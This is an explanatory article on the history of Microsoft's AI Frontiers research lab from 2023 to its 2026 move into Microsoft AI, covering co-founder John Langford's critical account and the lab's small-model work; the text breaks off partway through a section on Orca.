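# Microsoft's AI Frontiers research group, from its founding in 2023 to its move into Microsoft AI in 2026

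## How AI Frontiers was founded, what it set out to do and who worked there

AI Frontiers was a lab of about 50 people inside Microsoft Research. It started in October 2023, led by the computer scientist Ece Kamar, and worked on small language models, AI agents and ways of testing them, and new training methods. In September 2026 Microsoft moved the lab into Microsoft AI, the division under Mustafa Suleyman that builds the company's own large models. Microsoft says the lab's work continues there. John Langford, one of the founders, left the company and wrote in November 2026 that the group is over.

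### Language models, agents and scaling

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Klinger (2026), in *Conference Report*, describes a simple way to build one, which long predates today's chat systems: count how often each short run of words occurs in a large body of text, and work out from the counts how likely a new sentence is. The probability of a whole text breaks down into a chain of predictions:

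P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one word given all the words before it. A program that predicts the next word can therefore calculate the probability of any text. It can also write by repeatedly choosing a likely next word and adding it to the text. In current models, a neural network makes the prediction. It works on tokens, pieces of text that are often shorter than a word, and stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The small language models that AI Frontiers built have roughly 1 to 15 billion parameters, few enough that the models can run cheaply or on a personal device.

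Training usually has two stages, which Ahmed Awadallah, a research manager at the lab, explained in Microsoft Research's *Panel Discussion* (2024). In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text. In post-training, developers teach it particular skills or a particular style, using sample questions and answers or pairs of answers with the better one marked.

Scaling means improving models by using more parameters, data and computing power while the method stays largely the same. It had worked well by the time the lab started. Awadallah said on the same panel that reasoning at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's large model of 2023, had so far emerged only in very large models trained on very large amounts of data. His colleague Sébastien Bubeck took GPT-4 as proof that scaling could produce such abilities. He then asked which of the data, the network size and the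 computing power had been necessary, and how much counted as a lot: "Is 1 billion large? Is 10 billion large?" Bubeck called this a scientific question with enormous economic consequences, since whoever answers it can make everything smaller.

An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as running code or clicking on a web page. It works through a task step by step, using the result of each action to choose the next, whereas a chatbot answers a prompt and waits for another. Several agents can also share a task, with a program dividing it into smaller pieces and giving each piece to an agent with its own instructions and, if necessary, its own model. On the panel, Kamar compared this to the way people handle a complex problem.

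### The founding

Microsoft Research was more than thirty years old when AI Frontiers became part of it. Labs such as those in Redmond and New York City are named after their locations, and their researchers largely chose their own problems, alone or in small groups, on very different time horizons. Awadallah recalled that when he joined, he and his colleagues sorted their research by whether it was two, three or five years from becoming a product. A finished idea then passed from the researcher to a research software engineer, a program manager and finally a product engineer. On the Microsoft Research podcast *Ideas*, Rafah Hosn, who ran program management at AI Frontiers, remembered piloting an invention for three months to see whether it worked and then taking a year to turn it into a product.

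In *The End of AI Frontiers*, Langford (2026) traced the lab to his conclusion in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, that research needed more organization than was typical at Microsoft Research. Other research groups were putting so much support and focus behind their work that one person's clever idea would probably arrive late. It would probably also fail to convince, because one person could not assemble strong enough baselines. A baseline is the existing method against which a researcher measures a new one, and for language models it is itself a model that somebody has to train well. If a new training rule beats a carelessly trained standard model by a few points, nobody can tell whether the rule is good or the comparison was easy. A fair comparison takes data, engineering and many hours on expensive chips, and a researcher working alone seldom has all of them.

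"Several other folks thought similarly," Langford continued, and together they organized the new lab within Microsoft Research, with Kamar as its director. According to EconoTimes in *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has described Langford as a founding member of Microsoft Research New York and as the principal developer of Vowpal Wabbit, an open-source machine learning program whose first public version appeared in 2007. He was president on the 2021 board of the International Conference on Machine Learning. He specialized in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and had discussed it with Hosn on a Microsoft Research podcast in 2019.

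The lab's leaders gave their own reasons for it on a panel at Microsoft Research's Research Forum on 30 January 2024. Kamar said the moment called for speed and for coordination "on a very well-defined mission". The new lab had to understand how its projects fitted together and keep asking whether they were still the right ones or whether some should end, she said, rather than explore independent research directions and make progress on each. Bubeck added that nobody knew where AI would be in ten years, so planning over the usual research horizons had become meaningless. Awadallah said some findings now affected products within weeks or months.

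Products figured much more in this account than in Langford's. Ashley Llorens, the Microsoft vice president who moderated the panel, expected AI Frontiers to provide a more coherent way to get research results into products. Kamar said that the research directions had come from working with product groups and seeing where their systems fell short. Hosn described what she called co-innovation, in which a product team's scientists and the lab's researchers work on the same question together. She wanted questions that would take some months to answer, and thought a frontier lab should not work on anything a product team could ship the following week.

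The panel was a company event meant to present a new lab, and Langford was writing three years later, after he had left. The two accounts still agree on the main point, that the founders wanted a lab where many people worked on a few chosen directions because they thought the older way of working had become too slow.

### The stated aims from 2024 to 2026

On the panel, Kamar described the lab's mission as "expanding the frontiers of AI capabilities" and its work as a pyramid. General models, such as the lab's small Phi models, formed the base. The next layer was specialization, the further training of a model for a particular skill or subject, which the team behind Orca, another family of models, was studying. Above that was orchestration, which uses software such as AutoGen to coordinate several agents on one task. These projects were already under way, and Kamar saw the new lab's job as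 working out how they connected.

She also wanted learning from use and evaluation at every level of the pyramid. She said the best systems of the time dealt with millions of people every day but didn't improve as a result, because nothing fed those interactions back into the model. She likened evaluation to headlights for a team moving fast, and said the lab had to measure both the model by itself and the whole system that developers build around it, including its prompts and orchestration. Early in the lab's life, Hosn described its work in much the same way on the podcast, with three layers of research, agents that learn on the job, and rigorous, responsible evaluation across all of it.

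By July 2024 the lab had summarized this as an aim to "expand the pareto frontier of AI capabilities, efficiency, and safety", in the opening of Microsoft Research's *Mission of AI Frontiers*. The Pareto frontier, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, is used to compare options when goals compete. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one, and the frontier consists of the options that no other option dominates. For example, three imaginary models could be compared only on test score and cost per task. The first scores 80 and costs 10 dollars, the second scores 70 and costs 2 dollars, and the third scores 65 and costs 4 dollars. The second dominates the third because it scores higher and costs less. The first two make up the frontier, and the choice between them depends on how much ten points are worth to the buyer. A new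 model that scored 75 for 2 dollars would push the frontier outward without being the most capable.

This aim suits a small lab and differs from building the most capable model regardless of cost. At least as worded, it also gives safety the same weight as capability and cost. Three teams were to pursue it. One worked on foundation models, the general models on which other systems are built. Another, called "next generation platform capabilities", explored more complex and collaborative forms of learning. The third, for evaluation and understanding, was to develop new benchmarks, metrics, visualizations and experiments for large models. Kamar used nearly the same three terms in her undated official biography, with "control" in place of safety.

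By April 2026 agents had taken over the mission. Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers*, the lab's main page, stated in that month's version that generative AI would keep its promise only once people looked at the world "through an agent-native lens". The idea was to imagine how people and agents would live and work together if nobody had to start from existing software and procedures. Under this heading the lab listed three themes:

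- adaptive agents, which run for a long time and learn, reason and adapt across different tasks, to close what the lab called the capability gap;
- agentic robustness, meaning consistent and trustworthy performance under real conditions, to close the reliability gap;
- agentic ecosystems, meaning new ways of working in which autonomous agents collaborate with people.

Unlike the 2024 version, the 2026 mission statement does not have foundation models as a heading or mention efficiency or safety. Some of this is probably only a change in wording. Robustness in the 2026 version clearly follows from evaluation in the earlier one, and the lab still counted small language models, synthetic data (training data written by models instead of people) and techniques for optimizing models among its achievements. But the lab did shift toward agents, and this affected some of its researchers more than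 others. Langford wrote that much of the lab's work had been figuring out how to make agents work, whereas several people in New York, himself included, wanted to develop new fundamental capabilities in the models themselves. Their research fits easily within the 2024 mission, but in the 2026 version it would have to go under adaptive agents, if anywhere.

### Leaders and staff

Kamar had been at Microsoft for 13 years when she presented the lab in January 2024, and had earlier been deputy director of Microsoft Research's Redmond lab. She had spent about a decade studying the effects of AI on society and how to make AI systems reliable, and Microsoft Research says she was instrumental in the company's responsible-AI efforts. She was also one of the Microsoft researchers who tested GPT-4 before its release. She began as the lab's managing director, and by July 2026 she was a corporate vice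 president and the lab's director.

It is unclear who else belonged to the founding leadership, because no full list seems to be public. The best dated evidence comes from the January 2024 panel. When Llorens mentioned that Kamar had recently taken on a new leadership role, she answered, "With Sébastien and Ahmed, as well." This places Bubeck and Awadallah among the lab's leaders at or near its start, although the transcript gives Bubeck's title as vice president at Microsoft GenAI, another part of the company. Langford counts himself among the people who organized the lab and refers to "every other founding AIF leadership team member", which implies that he was one too, but he names none of the others. Microsoft Research says Hosn helped create the organization and worked closely with "the Leadership Team", which could mean that she belonged to it or that she supported it from outside. Without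 a full list, readers cannot check for each person Langford's statement that all the other founding leaders seem to have reached a conclusion similar to his own.

The senior staff's roles are better documented than their ranks at the founding. Awadallah was a senior principal research manager in January 2024. Microsoft later introduced him as a partner research manager who worked on agent systems such as AutoGen and on small models, particularly Phi-4-reasoning. Hosn had moved from research to product work and engineering, then back to research. At AI Frontiers, she and her program managers asked who could use a result and for what, and kept projects moving toward their milestones. Saleema Amershi worked on agents and their evaluation. She is listed last of eight authors on SentinelBench, a June 2026 benchmark for agents that monitor something over a long period, and in computer science the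 last place often goes to the senior researcher.

The data behind the lab's page, Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2024), includes a list of the whole staff from July 2026, two months before the move. It has 53 names under "Team", including some interns, which is close to Langford's figure of about 50. Kamar, Langford, Awadallah, Amershi and Hosn are among them. Rajan Chari, Victor Dibia, Dylan Foster, Andrey Kolobov and Paul Mineiro are listed separately as alumni, and Bubeck is in neither group. Kamar's biography calls AI Frontiers a "non-geographical, mission-focused lab", and the New York researchers belonged to it while remaining in New York.

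### Working methods, shared code and computing power

Langford, a founder of the lab, said it set its course mostly "somewhere in the messy middle" between top-down and bottom-up, and that disagreements were sometimes quite hard to settle. His overall impression was still that the lab did pioneering work, given its size and compared with what its members had been able to do before.

The author lists of the lab's papers are a more concrete sign that people pooled their efforts rather than pursuing ideas alone, which had worried Langford in 2023. Fifteen people signed the June 2026 paper on Fara-1.5, a model that operates a computer through the screen, and 13 of them, about a quarter of the lab, are on the following month's staff list.

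Hosn emphasized speed when she described the lab's early culture. She said that if an invention took three months to test, four others, from Microsoft or elsewhere, would have surpassed it by then. She wanted people who would take risks, fail fast and change direction, and who would think about users while still shaping an idea. When Huizinga asked how she would measure the lab's success, Hosn put its culture first, meaning enthusiasm and enough skepticism to ask hard questions, followed by scientific progress and insights useful to Microsoft and others.

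The lab published its research and released much of its software and many of its models for anyone to use, but each release had to pass a review. Awadallah told the panel that his team had never released the first Orca model. The researchers had wanted to share it, but nobody was sure yet what a safe release required, and they took time to work out a procedure with the rest of the company. Hosn tried to involve the company's privacy, legal and responsible-AI specialists at the start of a project, to avoid discovering a problem at the end and having to go back.

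Kamar also wanted close ties with the rest of Microsoft Research, whose traditional labs could pursue riskier and slower work than hers. This led AI Frontiers to build a monorepo, a single repository that holds the code of many projects, and, Langford wrote, to share it by default with all of Microsoft Research. It contained a complete codebase for pretraining models at "edge scale", meaning small enough for phones, laptops and similar devices. Such a pipeline takes substantial effort to build well, and Langford knew of at least four attempts. The other three were in repositories that were not open to all of Microsoft Research, so other researchers there could not simply build on them.

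Langford presented this codebase outside the company in a keynote, "Research at AI Speed", at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) in San Francisco in early October 2026. AI Frontiers had then been part of Microsoft AI for about a month. Klinger reports that the conference, in its third year, accepted 856 of 2,939 submitted papers and sold out at 3,000 participants. Its main program had a single track, so no other talks were scheduled against his.

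Computing power remained scarce throughout. Langford called it an "often-severe bottleneck", without giving figures. The shortage directly affected the lab's original purpose because strong baselines require a lot of computing power. To test one change to a training method, researchers have to train at least two models, with and without the change, and usually more to rule out chance. A small lab can do this many times with billion-parameter models, but it can seldom test on its own machines whether a gain found at that size would hold in a model a hundred times larger.

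## Microsoft's account: the lab continues inside Microsoft AI

Microsoft announced the move in a short notice dated 14 September 2026 at the top of the lab's web page. Microsoft Research wrote that AI Frontiers "is now part of Microsoft AI" and would pursue the "same goal of frontier and cutting edge agentic and model research" there. The notice came some days after the reorganization, which Langford dates to early September. In its one sentence of explanation, Microsoft Research called Microsoft AI a "natural fit" because of the division's focus on "humanist superintelligence", its name for its long-term aim, and on AI systems that address real problems and serve people.

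Most of the notice describes the lab's record. It lists the Phi models, AgentInstruct (a method for producing synthetic data), the Fara models for operating a computer, and four projects on agents: AutoGen, Magentic-One, MagenticUI and Magentic Marketplace. It also mentions benchmarks, safety research and red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). All of this is work on small models or agents. The notice omits the new training methods from New York, although an earlier version of the page had counted "model optimization techniques" among the lab's achievements. The notice is short, so the omission proves little, but it may indicate which research Microsoft had in mind when it promised continuity.

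Below the notice, the page still lists the lab's three research themes of adaptive agents, agentic robustness and agentic ecosystems, so in that literal sense the goal is the same. It also still includes a commitment to publishing and open source, though that passage may be left over from before the move. Microsoft did not say who would lead the lab after the move, whether its 50 or so people would stay together, or how much computing power they would get. It promised "more exciting news on this transition soon". No later statement about the move by Microsoft, Suleyman or Kamar seems to be public, and when EconoTimes covered the dispute on 15 November, it gave Microsoft's position from September.

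### How Microsoft AI came to build its own large models

Microsoft AI started as a consumer AI organization, quite different from what it was when it took in the lab two and a half years later. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella, told employees that Suleyman and Karén Simonyan were joining to form a new organization for Copilot, the company's AI assistant, and other consumer AI products and research (Nadella, 2024, *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*). Both came from Inflection, a start-up they had co-founded, and brought several of its staff with them. Suleyman became chief executive of the division and Simonyan its chief scientist. Nadella also gave Suleyman the teams behind the Bing search engine and the Edge browser, and a group called GenAI, apparently the one in which Sébastien Bubeck, an early leader of AI Frontiers,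 was a vice president.

Nadella wrote in the same memo that Microsoft would continue to build products on OpenAI's models. Its agreement with OpenAI left it little choice. The agreement barred Microsoft from pursuing its own research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as a person at most mental tasks, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025) in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*. It also capped the computing power Microsoft could use to train a model. Microsoft could still build smaller models and was developing some, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025). These limits may be one reason a lab for small, efficient models suited Microsoft in those years, although the lab's founders gave other reasons.

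A renegotiated agreement removed the restriction, and on 6 November 2025 Suleyman announced the MAI (Microsoft AI) Superintelligence Team, which he would lead. He told Goldman and Kahn that the division had been working on "self-sufficiency" for about a year and would need several more to get fully onto that path. Microsoft planned to keep its early access to OpenAI's best models in the meantime. The team had already hired researchers from Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

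Ten months before the move, Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, was publicly asking for researchers of the kind that AI Frontiers employed, which is relevant to Microsoft's case. He told Axios that he was looking for "folks with more fundamental research capabilities", and in his founding essay he hoped to make the team "the world's best place to research and build AI, bar none". These are recruiting statements, so they aren't evidence of how the team divided its time or its chips.

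### What Microsoft means by humanist superintelligence

Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human performance at all tasks. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) described a narrower goal of building very advanced systems that start from a particular problem, tend to be specific to one field, and operate within limits rather than with a high degree of autonomy. He wrote that people must stay in control of these systems. He was committed to both avoiding harm and speeding up technology, but put avoiding harm first.

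His main example was medicine. Microsoft AI had tested a system called MAI-DxO on the case challenges of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which readers make a diagnosis from a list of symptoms. By Suleyman's figures, it solved 85 percent of them, while doctors solved about 20 percent at most and ordered many more expensive tests. He expected a set of specialized systems like this to be easier to contain than one system that could do everything.

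In an interview with Albergotti (2025) for *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, Suleyman said it would be necessary to give up some capability so that people could stay in charge. Albergotti reported that people also have to be able to control models in a language they understand, not in the columns of numbers that models use internally. A model that does more of its reasoning in hidden states, the lists of numbers it uses to represent text, is harder to supervise in this way.

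This background helps explain the "natural fit" in the notice. Suleyman called MAI-DxO an orchestrator, and orchestration was one of the layers in Kamar's 2024 plan for the lab. The lab's work on red teaming and benchmarks could help show whether a system stays within its limits. Albergotti thought Microsoft's business customers would happily accept average intelligence with superhuman reliability, and such reliability is close to what the lab called agentic robustness. Suleyman wanted to restrict autonomy, so the fit is weaker for the lab's adaptive agents, which are supposed to run for a long time and learn as they go. But a division that wants controllable agents needs people who know how agents fail, and AI Frontiers had been studying this since it began.

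### The reorganization of March 2026 and the hires from the Allen Institute

Suleyman ran Microsoft AI as both a product organization and a model builder for its first two years. On 17 March 2026, he and Nadella combined the consumer and business versions of Copilot under another executive, Jacob Andreou, and announced the change in two memos to employees (*Announcing Copilot leadership update*). Suleyman kept a role in product strategy but wrote that he could now "focus all my energy on our Superintelligence efforts" and deliver world-class models over the next five years. Fortune (2026) took the change as a sign that Microsoft was growing more serious about having its own models, after investing $13 billion in OpenAI and later working with Anthropic.

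The memos give three uses for such models: tuning versions for businesses to improve Microsoft's products, lowering the cost of running AI for its customers, and achieving what Nadella called "the next set of research breakthroughs". Research is therefore part of the official plan, though Suleyman's memo puts more weight on size. He wrote that the mission required building frontier models "at scale", that everything else followed from this, and that the division had secured its long-term supply of computing power. In June, Suleyman's *Building a hill-climbing machine* (2026) announced seven models developed inside Microsoft AI. It again began with computing power, and predicted that the amount used to train frontier models would grow another thousandfold in three years.

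Microsoft AI's hires in the week after the March memos are the strongest evidence that it also wanted researchers. GeekWire reported that Microsoft was hiring four people for Suleyman's organization from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle. Ali Farhadi had been Ai2's chief executive for more than two and a half years, and Sophie Lebrecht had been its chief operating officer. Hanna Hajishirzi was one of the leaders of OLMo, Ai2's open-source language model, and Ranjay Krishna had led the development of its Molmo models, which process images as well as text. Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna kept their posts at the University of Washington.

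Like AI Frontiers, Ai2 released its models openly and was known for training them efficiently, with far less money than the big companies had. GeekWire also described the pressure behind the departures. Ai2's main funder was expected to favor applications of AI over building general models, and the institute's board had asked whether a charity should spend its money trying to keep up with the largest companies. According to the board's chair, Farhadi wanted to work at the extreme frontier, where companies spend billions on training. Microsoft could offer him that. If leading researchers would leave a small, open lab for Microsoft AI's resources, Microsoft could at least reasonably expect another small lab to do well there.

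By August Farhadi was leading the Superintelligence team. Foley (2026) interviewed him in *Microsoft 2.5* about the team's plans to build Microsoft's own frontier models and tune them for particular industries, which he described as a long-term mission of self-sufficiency. The interview appeared on 27 August, days before the move. Farhadi's position complicates Langford's objection to the division's leaders from Inflection and their preference for scaling, because he came from Ai2. However, Suleyman still ranked above him, and Microsoft's notice places AI Frontiers in Microsoft AI without specifying which team it joined.

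### New leaders at Microsoft Research

Microsoft Research, the division the lab left, also changed leadership. Peter Lee had run it since September 2022, so AI Frontiers started under him and spent most of its existence in his division. In March 2026 he became president of Microsoft Science, a smaller post covering the physical, biological and medical sciences. He said he wanted fewer management duties and more time for technical work, according to GeekWire. His successor, Igor Tsyganskiy, had been Microsoft's chief information security officer since 2023 and kept that job. Tsyganskiy called foundational research essential to the company's success and said it was equally important to "translate these advances into real-world impact".

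Lee then left Microsoft. Stiffler (2026), in *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky*, reported on 1 October that Lee and Roslansky had announced their departures that week, about two weeks after the notice on the lab's page. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s departing science president plans to join Mercedes F1 team*, reported that Lee planned to advise the Mercedes Formula 1 team on AI. Herrera described his exit as one of many departures in 2026, as Nadella shifted the company toward selling AI to businesses and through its cloud.

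Neither Herrera nor GeekWire connects any of this with AI Frontiers. The dates fit two equally possible explanations. The new head of research, who had a second demanding job, may have been less inclined to keep the lab than the man under whom it started. Or Nadella and Suleyman may have wanted the lab for Microsoft AI and would have got it whoever led research.

### The case for merging the two groups

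The only reason Microsoft gave publicly was that the lab's aims fit those of Microsoft AI. Much of the remaining case for the merger comes from Langford, who objected to the result but conceded that the merger could make sense on the surface. He wrote that putting two AI organizations together creates opportunities to concentrate effort better. He and his colleagues had founded AI Frontiers in 2023 on the same argument about researchers working alone, and by 2026 much the same could be said of a lab of 50 people with too few chips.

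A more specific version of the argument is that the two groups were duplicating work. Langford did not say who ran the other three model-building pipelines he knew of, but Microsoft AI must have had a pipeline, since it had announced seven models of its own in June. The two groups were therefore probably solving some of the same problems. They would have overlapped most in preparing data and testing finished models. The overlap was probably smaller in the training code, because the AI Frontiers pipeline was for small models, and spreading a very large model over thousands of chips is a separate engineering problem.

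Then there is computing power, which was scarce at the lab. The cost of training a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens it reads:

training cost ∝ parameters × tokens

A researcher who improves a model with 1 billion parameters may want to know whether the improvement also works at 100 billion. If the amount of training text grows in the same proportion, each training run takes 100 × 100, or 10,000, times as much computation. A lab of 50 people can hardly ever pay for that. Microsoft AI might be able to, since it trains large models anyway, and Suleyman had written in November 2025 that a new cluster of Nvidia's GB200 chips was already running. Microsoft never publicly offered the lab a share of these chips, so the benefit to the lab is an inference. It also depends on the division's priorities, because chips used for research comparisons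 are unavailable for training its next product model.

The two groups also had different strengths. Langford wrote that AI Frontiers was ahead of Microsoft AI in some places and behind it in others, but he didn't say where. Judging by their records, the lab was probably ahead in agents and small models, and the division in large-scale training. Small models would have been useful to Suleyman, who wanted to lower the cost of serving customers. To use invented figures, if a small model could handle 60 percent of requests at a tenth of the large model's cost, the total bill would fall to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46 of what it was, even if the large model didn't improve. AI Frontiers had been working on this kind of saving from the start, and its stated aim in 2024 was to push out the frontier of capability, efficiency and safety together.

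Finally, Microsoft AI could offer a shorter way into products. Suleyman told prospective recruits that the company's product teams gave the division's models the chance to reach billions of users. He was not writing about AI Frontiers, but the lab's leaders had wanted close ties with product teams since its early days. Inside Microsoft AI, they would no longer have to persuade another division to use a new training method in one of the company's main models. They would still have to persuade the people in charge of those models, and Langford says he could not even get his ideas seriously considered.

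## John Langford's account: the group is over

Langford gave his account in a short post on his blog, *Machine Learning (Theory)*, on 6 November 2026, about two months after the reorganization. By then he had left Microsoft. He explained why he thought AI Frontiers could not do its work inside Microsoft AI, and why he had not gone back to Microsoft Research.

### Why he thought the merger would fail

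Langford accepted that merging two AI groups could be beneficial, but he objected to the people in charge. Microsoft AI's leaders had come from Inflection, and he described their core philosophy as "scaling, and aggressively not research". He expected this to shock readers who assume that companies improve their models through research. He also noted that Microsoft AI was much larger than the lab, so the 50 newcomers would have to adapt if the two philosophies clashed.

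Once a company has settled how to build and train its models and has fixed its chip budget, the main thing left to improve is the training data. Staff collect more text, filter out the bad parts and have other models write new examples. Langford wrote that a scaling-only organization puts its main effort into this work, and that it was "quite a step away" from what his group did. A researcher with a new rule for updating a model's parameters has little to do there unless the people running the training are willing to change their method.

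That describes the New York researchers well, but it is less true of the lab as a whole. The AgentInstruct and Phi teams already worked with synthetic data and might have found plenty to do in a division focused mainly on data. Langford's "we" sometimes means all 50 people and sometimes a handful in New York, and the incompatibility is much greater for the New York group.

He added that there was "plenty of evidence that they just did not really want us". He gave no example.

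### What he concedes about scale

Langford concedes to the other side that bigger models make better predictions and that, for a business, the returns to scale are far easier to forecast than the returns to research. A developer can train a series of small models, see how the error falls as computing power grows, and extend the curve to estimate what a larger budget will buy, but can't do the same for an idea that no one has had yet.

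A return can be easy to forecast and still be the lower one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company can spend a sum on a larger training run that will certainly bring a gain worth 10. It could instead spend the same sum on a research project with a one-in-five chance of a gain worth 100, and otherwise nothing. The project's expected return is 0.2 × 100 = 20, twice that of the training run, but four times out of five the manager who chose it ends up with nothing. Now suppose the company has ten such sums to spend. Ten training runs bring 100 for certain. Ten independent projects bring 200 on average, and the chance that at least one succeeds, which is enough to match the training runs, is

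1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

A large company can therefore take risks that would be unwise for a single manager. The argument depends on the odds, though. If a project has a one-in-twenty chance of success, its expected return drops to 5 and the training run is the better choice. Langford does not estimate the real odds, which are very hard to know in advance.

Langford opposes a policy of scaling alone, which he called "both misdirected and not fun". He thought it an understandable mistake, because people who have to balance two competing ideals, in this case innovation and size, are tempted to adopt one completely and drop the other. His position is fairly modest, since he only has to show that some research is worth funding alongside scale, not that research beats scale. His main evidence was a set of experiments at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. He took them to suggest that a design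 close to one of his own might match a model twice its size.

He had made a longer-term version of the argument in an earlier post, *Headroom for AI development*, written with help from Dylan Foster, who also worked at AI Frontiers, and Alex Lamb. The post warned against committing to one model architecture, or basic design, for the sake of short-term success. Speech recognition researchers spent decades on hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unobserved states that each produce sounds with certain probabilities. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, eventually overtook both these models and support vector machines, which sort examples into two classes by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them.

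These cases are good evidence that a dominant design can be replaced, but they don't help much in predicting when. The speech researchers got decades of use out of hidden Markov models before replacing them, and Suleyman's plan covered five years. Deep learning also won partly because it made good use of more data and faster chips, so an advocate of scaling could cite the same history.

### Why he did not return to Microsoft Research

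Langford talked to people at Microsoft Research about going back but decided against it. One of his two reasons was that he did not want to work at a company where his research had no path to real use. He had failed to get new ideas used, "or even seriously considered", while he was inside Microsoft AI, and he thought his chances would be even smaller from another division.

This is reasonable for new training methods, since Microsoft AI would have to use them. It is less convincing for agents and software tools, which product teams and outside developers can adopt without asking Microsoft AI. Langford also had very little time to get a new method into a large model. He does not say when he left, but he could have spent at most two months in the division. But two months is long enough to find out whether anyone will look at a proposal, and he says he didn't get even that far.

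His other reason was that he feared a breakdown of what he called the basic deal at Microsoft Research: "do good work and good things happen". As far as he could tell, the lab had done good work and was then "non-consensually reorged away". Research takes years and often fails, and people are more willing to do it if they trust management to leave a successful group in place, which Langford no longer did. He partly blamed the leaders of Microsoft Research, and expected more such moves until they developed the will to organize effectively. He had made much the same criticism of the division in 2023, when he and others founded the lab.

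Microsoft could reply that the move was the reward, because it brought a successful lab closer to the company's main models. Microsoft Research wrote its September notice in the lab's voice, using "we" and "our", and called the news exciting. But an official notice and a blog post by one founder who left are both poor evidence of how 50 people felt about a reorganization.

### Checking the account

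Langford saw the events himself, and the verifiable parts of his post, such as the date of the move and the size of the lab, are accurate. He also conceded a good deal to the other side and could imagine Microsoft becoming attractive for research again. But he has a stake in the argument. As EconoTimes noted, he co-authored the paper on the Full Bandwidth Transformer, the design he relies on to show that research is valuable.

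His charges against Microsoft AI are much harder to check. Langford names no executive, meeting, rejected proposal, canceled project or document. He may have had good reasons, such as a duty of confidentiality or concern for colleagues who stayed. But without such details, it is impossible to tell whether the division's leaders were hostile to research or merely uninterested in a few ideas. The difference matters because he argues against a scaling-only policy. If the division was paying for other kinds of research, the disagreement was about which research to fund.

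The public evidence on this is mixed. Farhadi, whom Foley interviewed as head of the Superintelligence team, did not come from Inflection, and GeekWire reported that more former researchers from the Allen Institute had joined him. But a division can hire researchers and then assign most of them to data and larger training runs. "Aggressively not research" is probably too strong for Microsoft AI as a whole, though it may accurately describe how Langford's own group was received.

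Other founders could help settle this. Langford wrote that every other member of the founding leadership team "seems to have come to a similar conclusion", but it is unclear which conclusion he meant. In the sentence before, he said that many people elsewhere can see the value of research, so he may have meant that the others had left or were leaving, or only that they agreed with him. But in mid-November EconoTimes found Kamar still listed as the lab's director. The listing may have been out of date, or she may have shared some of his views and stayed. EconoTimes quoted nobody from the lab except Langford.

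Press coverage repeated the news without adding another first-hand source. On 8 November the Egyptian daily Youm7 called the departure a blow to AI research and described Langford as the lab's founder, although he was one of several. The same day, the German trade site Dr. Web published *Microsofts KI-Labor AI Frontiers endet laut Mitgründer Langford* (Dobler, 2026), which named Langford in its headline as the source for the lab's end and discussed what the reorganization meant for companies that build on AutoGen.

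### What "over" could mean

Langford ended by saying that AI Frontiers is over. As EconoTimes noted, that could refer to the founders' original group or to the whole lab, which Microsoft says will continue, and he didn't make clear which. If he meant a lab inside Microsoft Research with its own say over what to work on, Microsoft's notice confirms at least that the lab has left Microsoft Research. If he meant that all of the lab's research has ended, his account contradicts Microsoft's.

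His wording favors the narrower meaning. Langford sent his best wishes to "the folks I leave behind" and regretted that there would be no internships "with the folks there" in the coming year, so he knew that people remained. He wrote that he had "situated my folks as best I could", which suggests that he found places for his own team, though he doesn't say where. He doesn't claim that work on agents has stopped. The statement also directly follows his criticism of Microsoft Research, so he was probably thinking of what he and his colleagues had set up there in 2023.

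The broader meaning is more plausible for the New York research, which Microsoft's notice leaves out. Microsoft Research listed nine projects as past work in July 2026, and the notice omits only two of them, Memento and Dion. Dion is a training method, and Langford counts its latest version, Dion3, among the New York work. Microsoft could keep its promise of "agentic and model research" without continuing to work on such methods. Langford and Microsoft could then both be right, each about a different part of the lab.

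### Where the two accounts part

Even if Langford meant only the original organization, he and Microsoft still differ on three points. One is how valuable a small group's research is compared with scale. Langford says it is valuable enough to matter to an industry whose investments are approaching a trillion dollars. Microsoft has not answered directly, but Suleyman put scale first in his March 2026 memo. Who is right depends largely on whether gains found in small models hold in much larger ones.

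They also differ on whether the lab's work had a path to use. Langford found none inside Microsoft AI. Microsoft Research's notice credited the lab with "significant value" to academic researchers and the open-source community, but it gave no example of a Microsoft product that uses the lab's work. Both accounts could be right, since outside developers could have used much of the work while Microsoft's own model builders ignored it.

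Whether the work continues may well vary by project, and the papers, software and staff changes since September are better evidence than Microsoft's notice or Langford's post.

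## Small language models trained on machine-generated data

In its September notice, Microsoft listed the Phi models and AgentInstruct first among the lab's achievements. Both are based on the idea that a small model can learn from text written by a larger one. The aim was to make models better without making them bigger, which matters to the dispute over scaling.

### Orca: learning from written-out reasoning

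In 2023 the usual method was to collect questions, have a strong model such as GPT-4 (the "teacher") answer them, and train a small model (the "student") on the pairs. The student learns little from an answer without the reasoning behind it. For example, a question might ask what 12 pens cost if 3 pens cost 2 dollars. If the training text gives only "8 dollars", the student has to get from question to answer in one step and may memorize the result. If the teacher writes that 12 pens make four groups of 3, and that four groups at 2 dollars each cost 8 dollars, each step follows easily from the one before, and the student can learn a procedure that works for other numbers.

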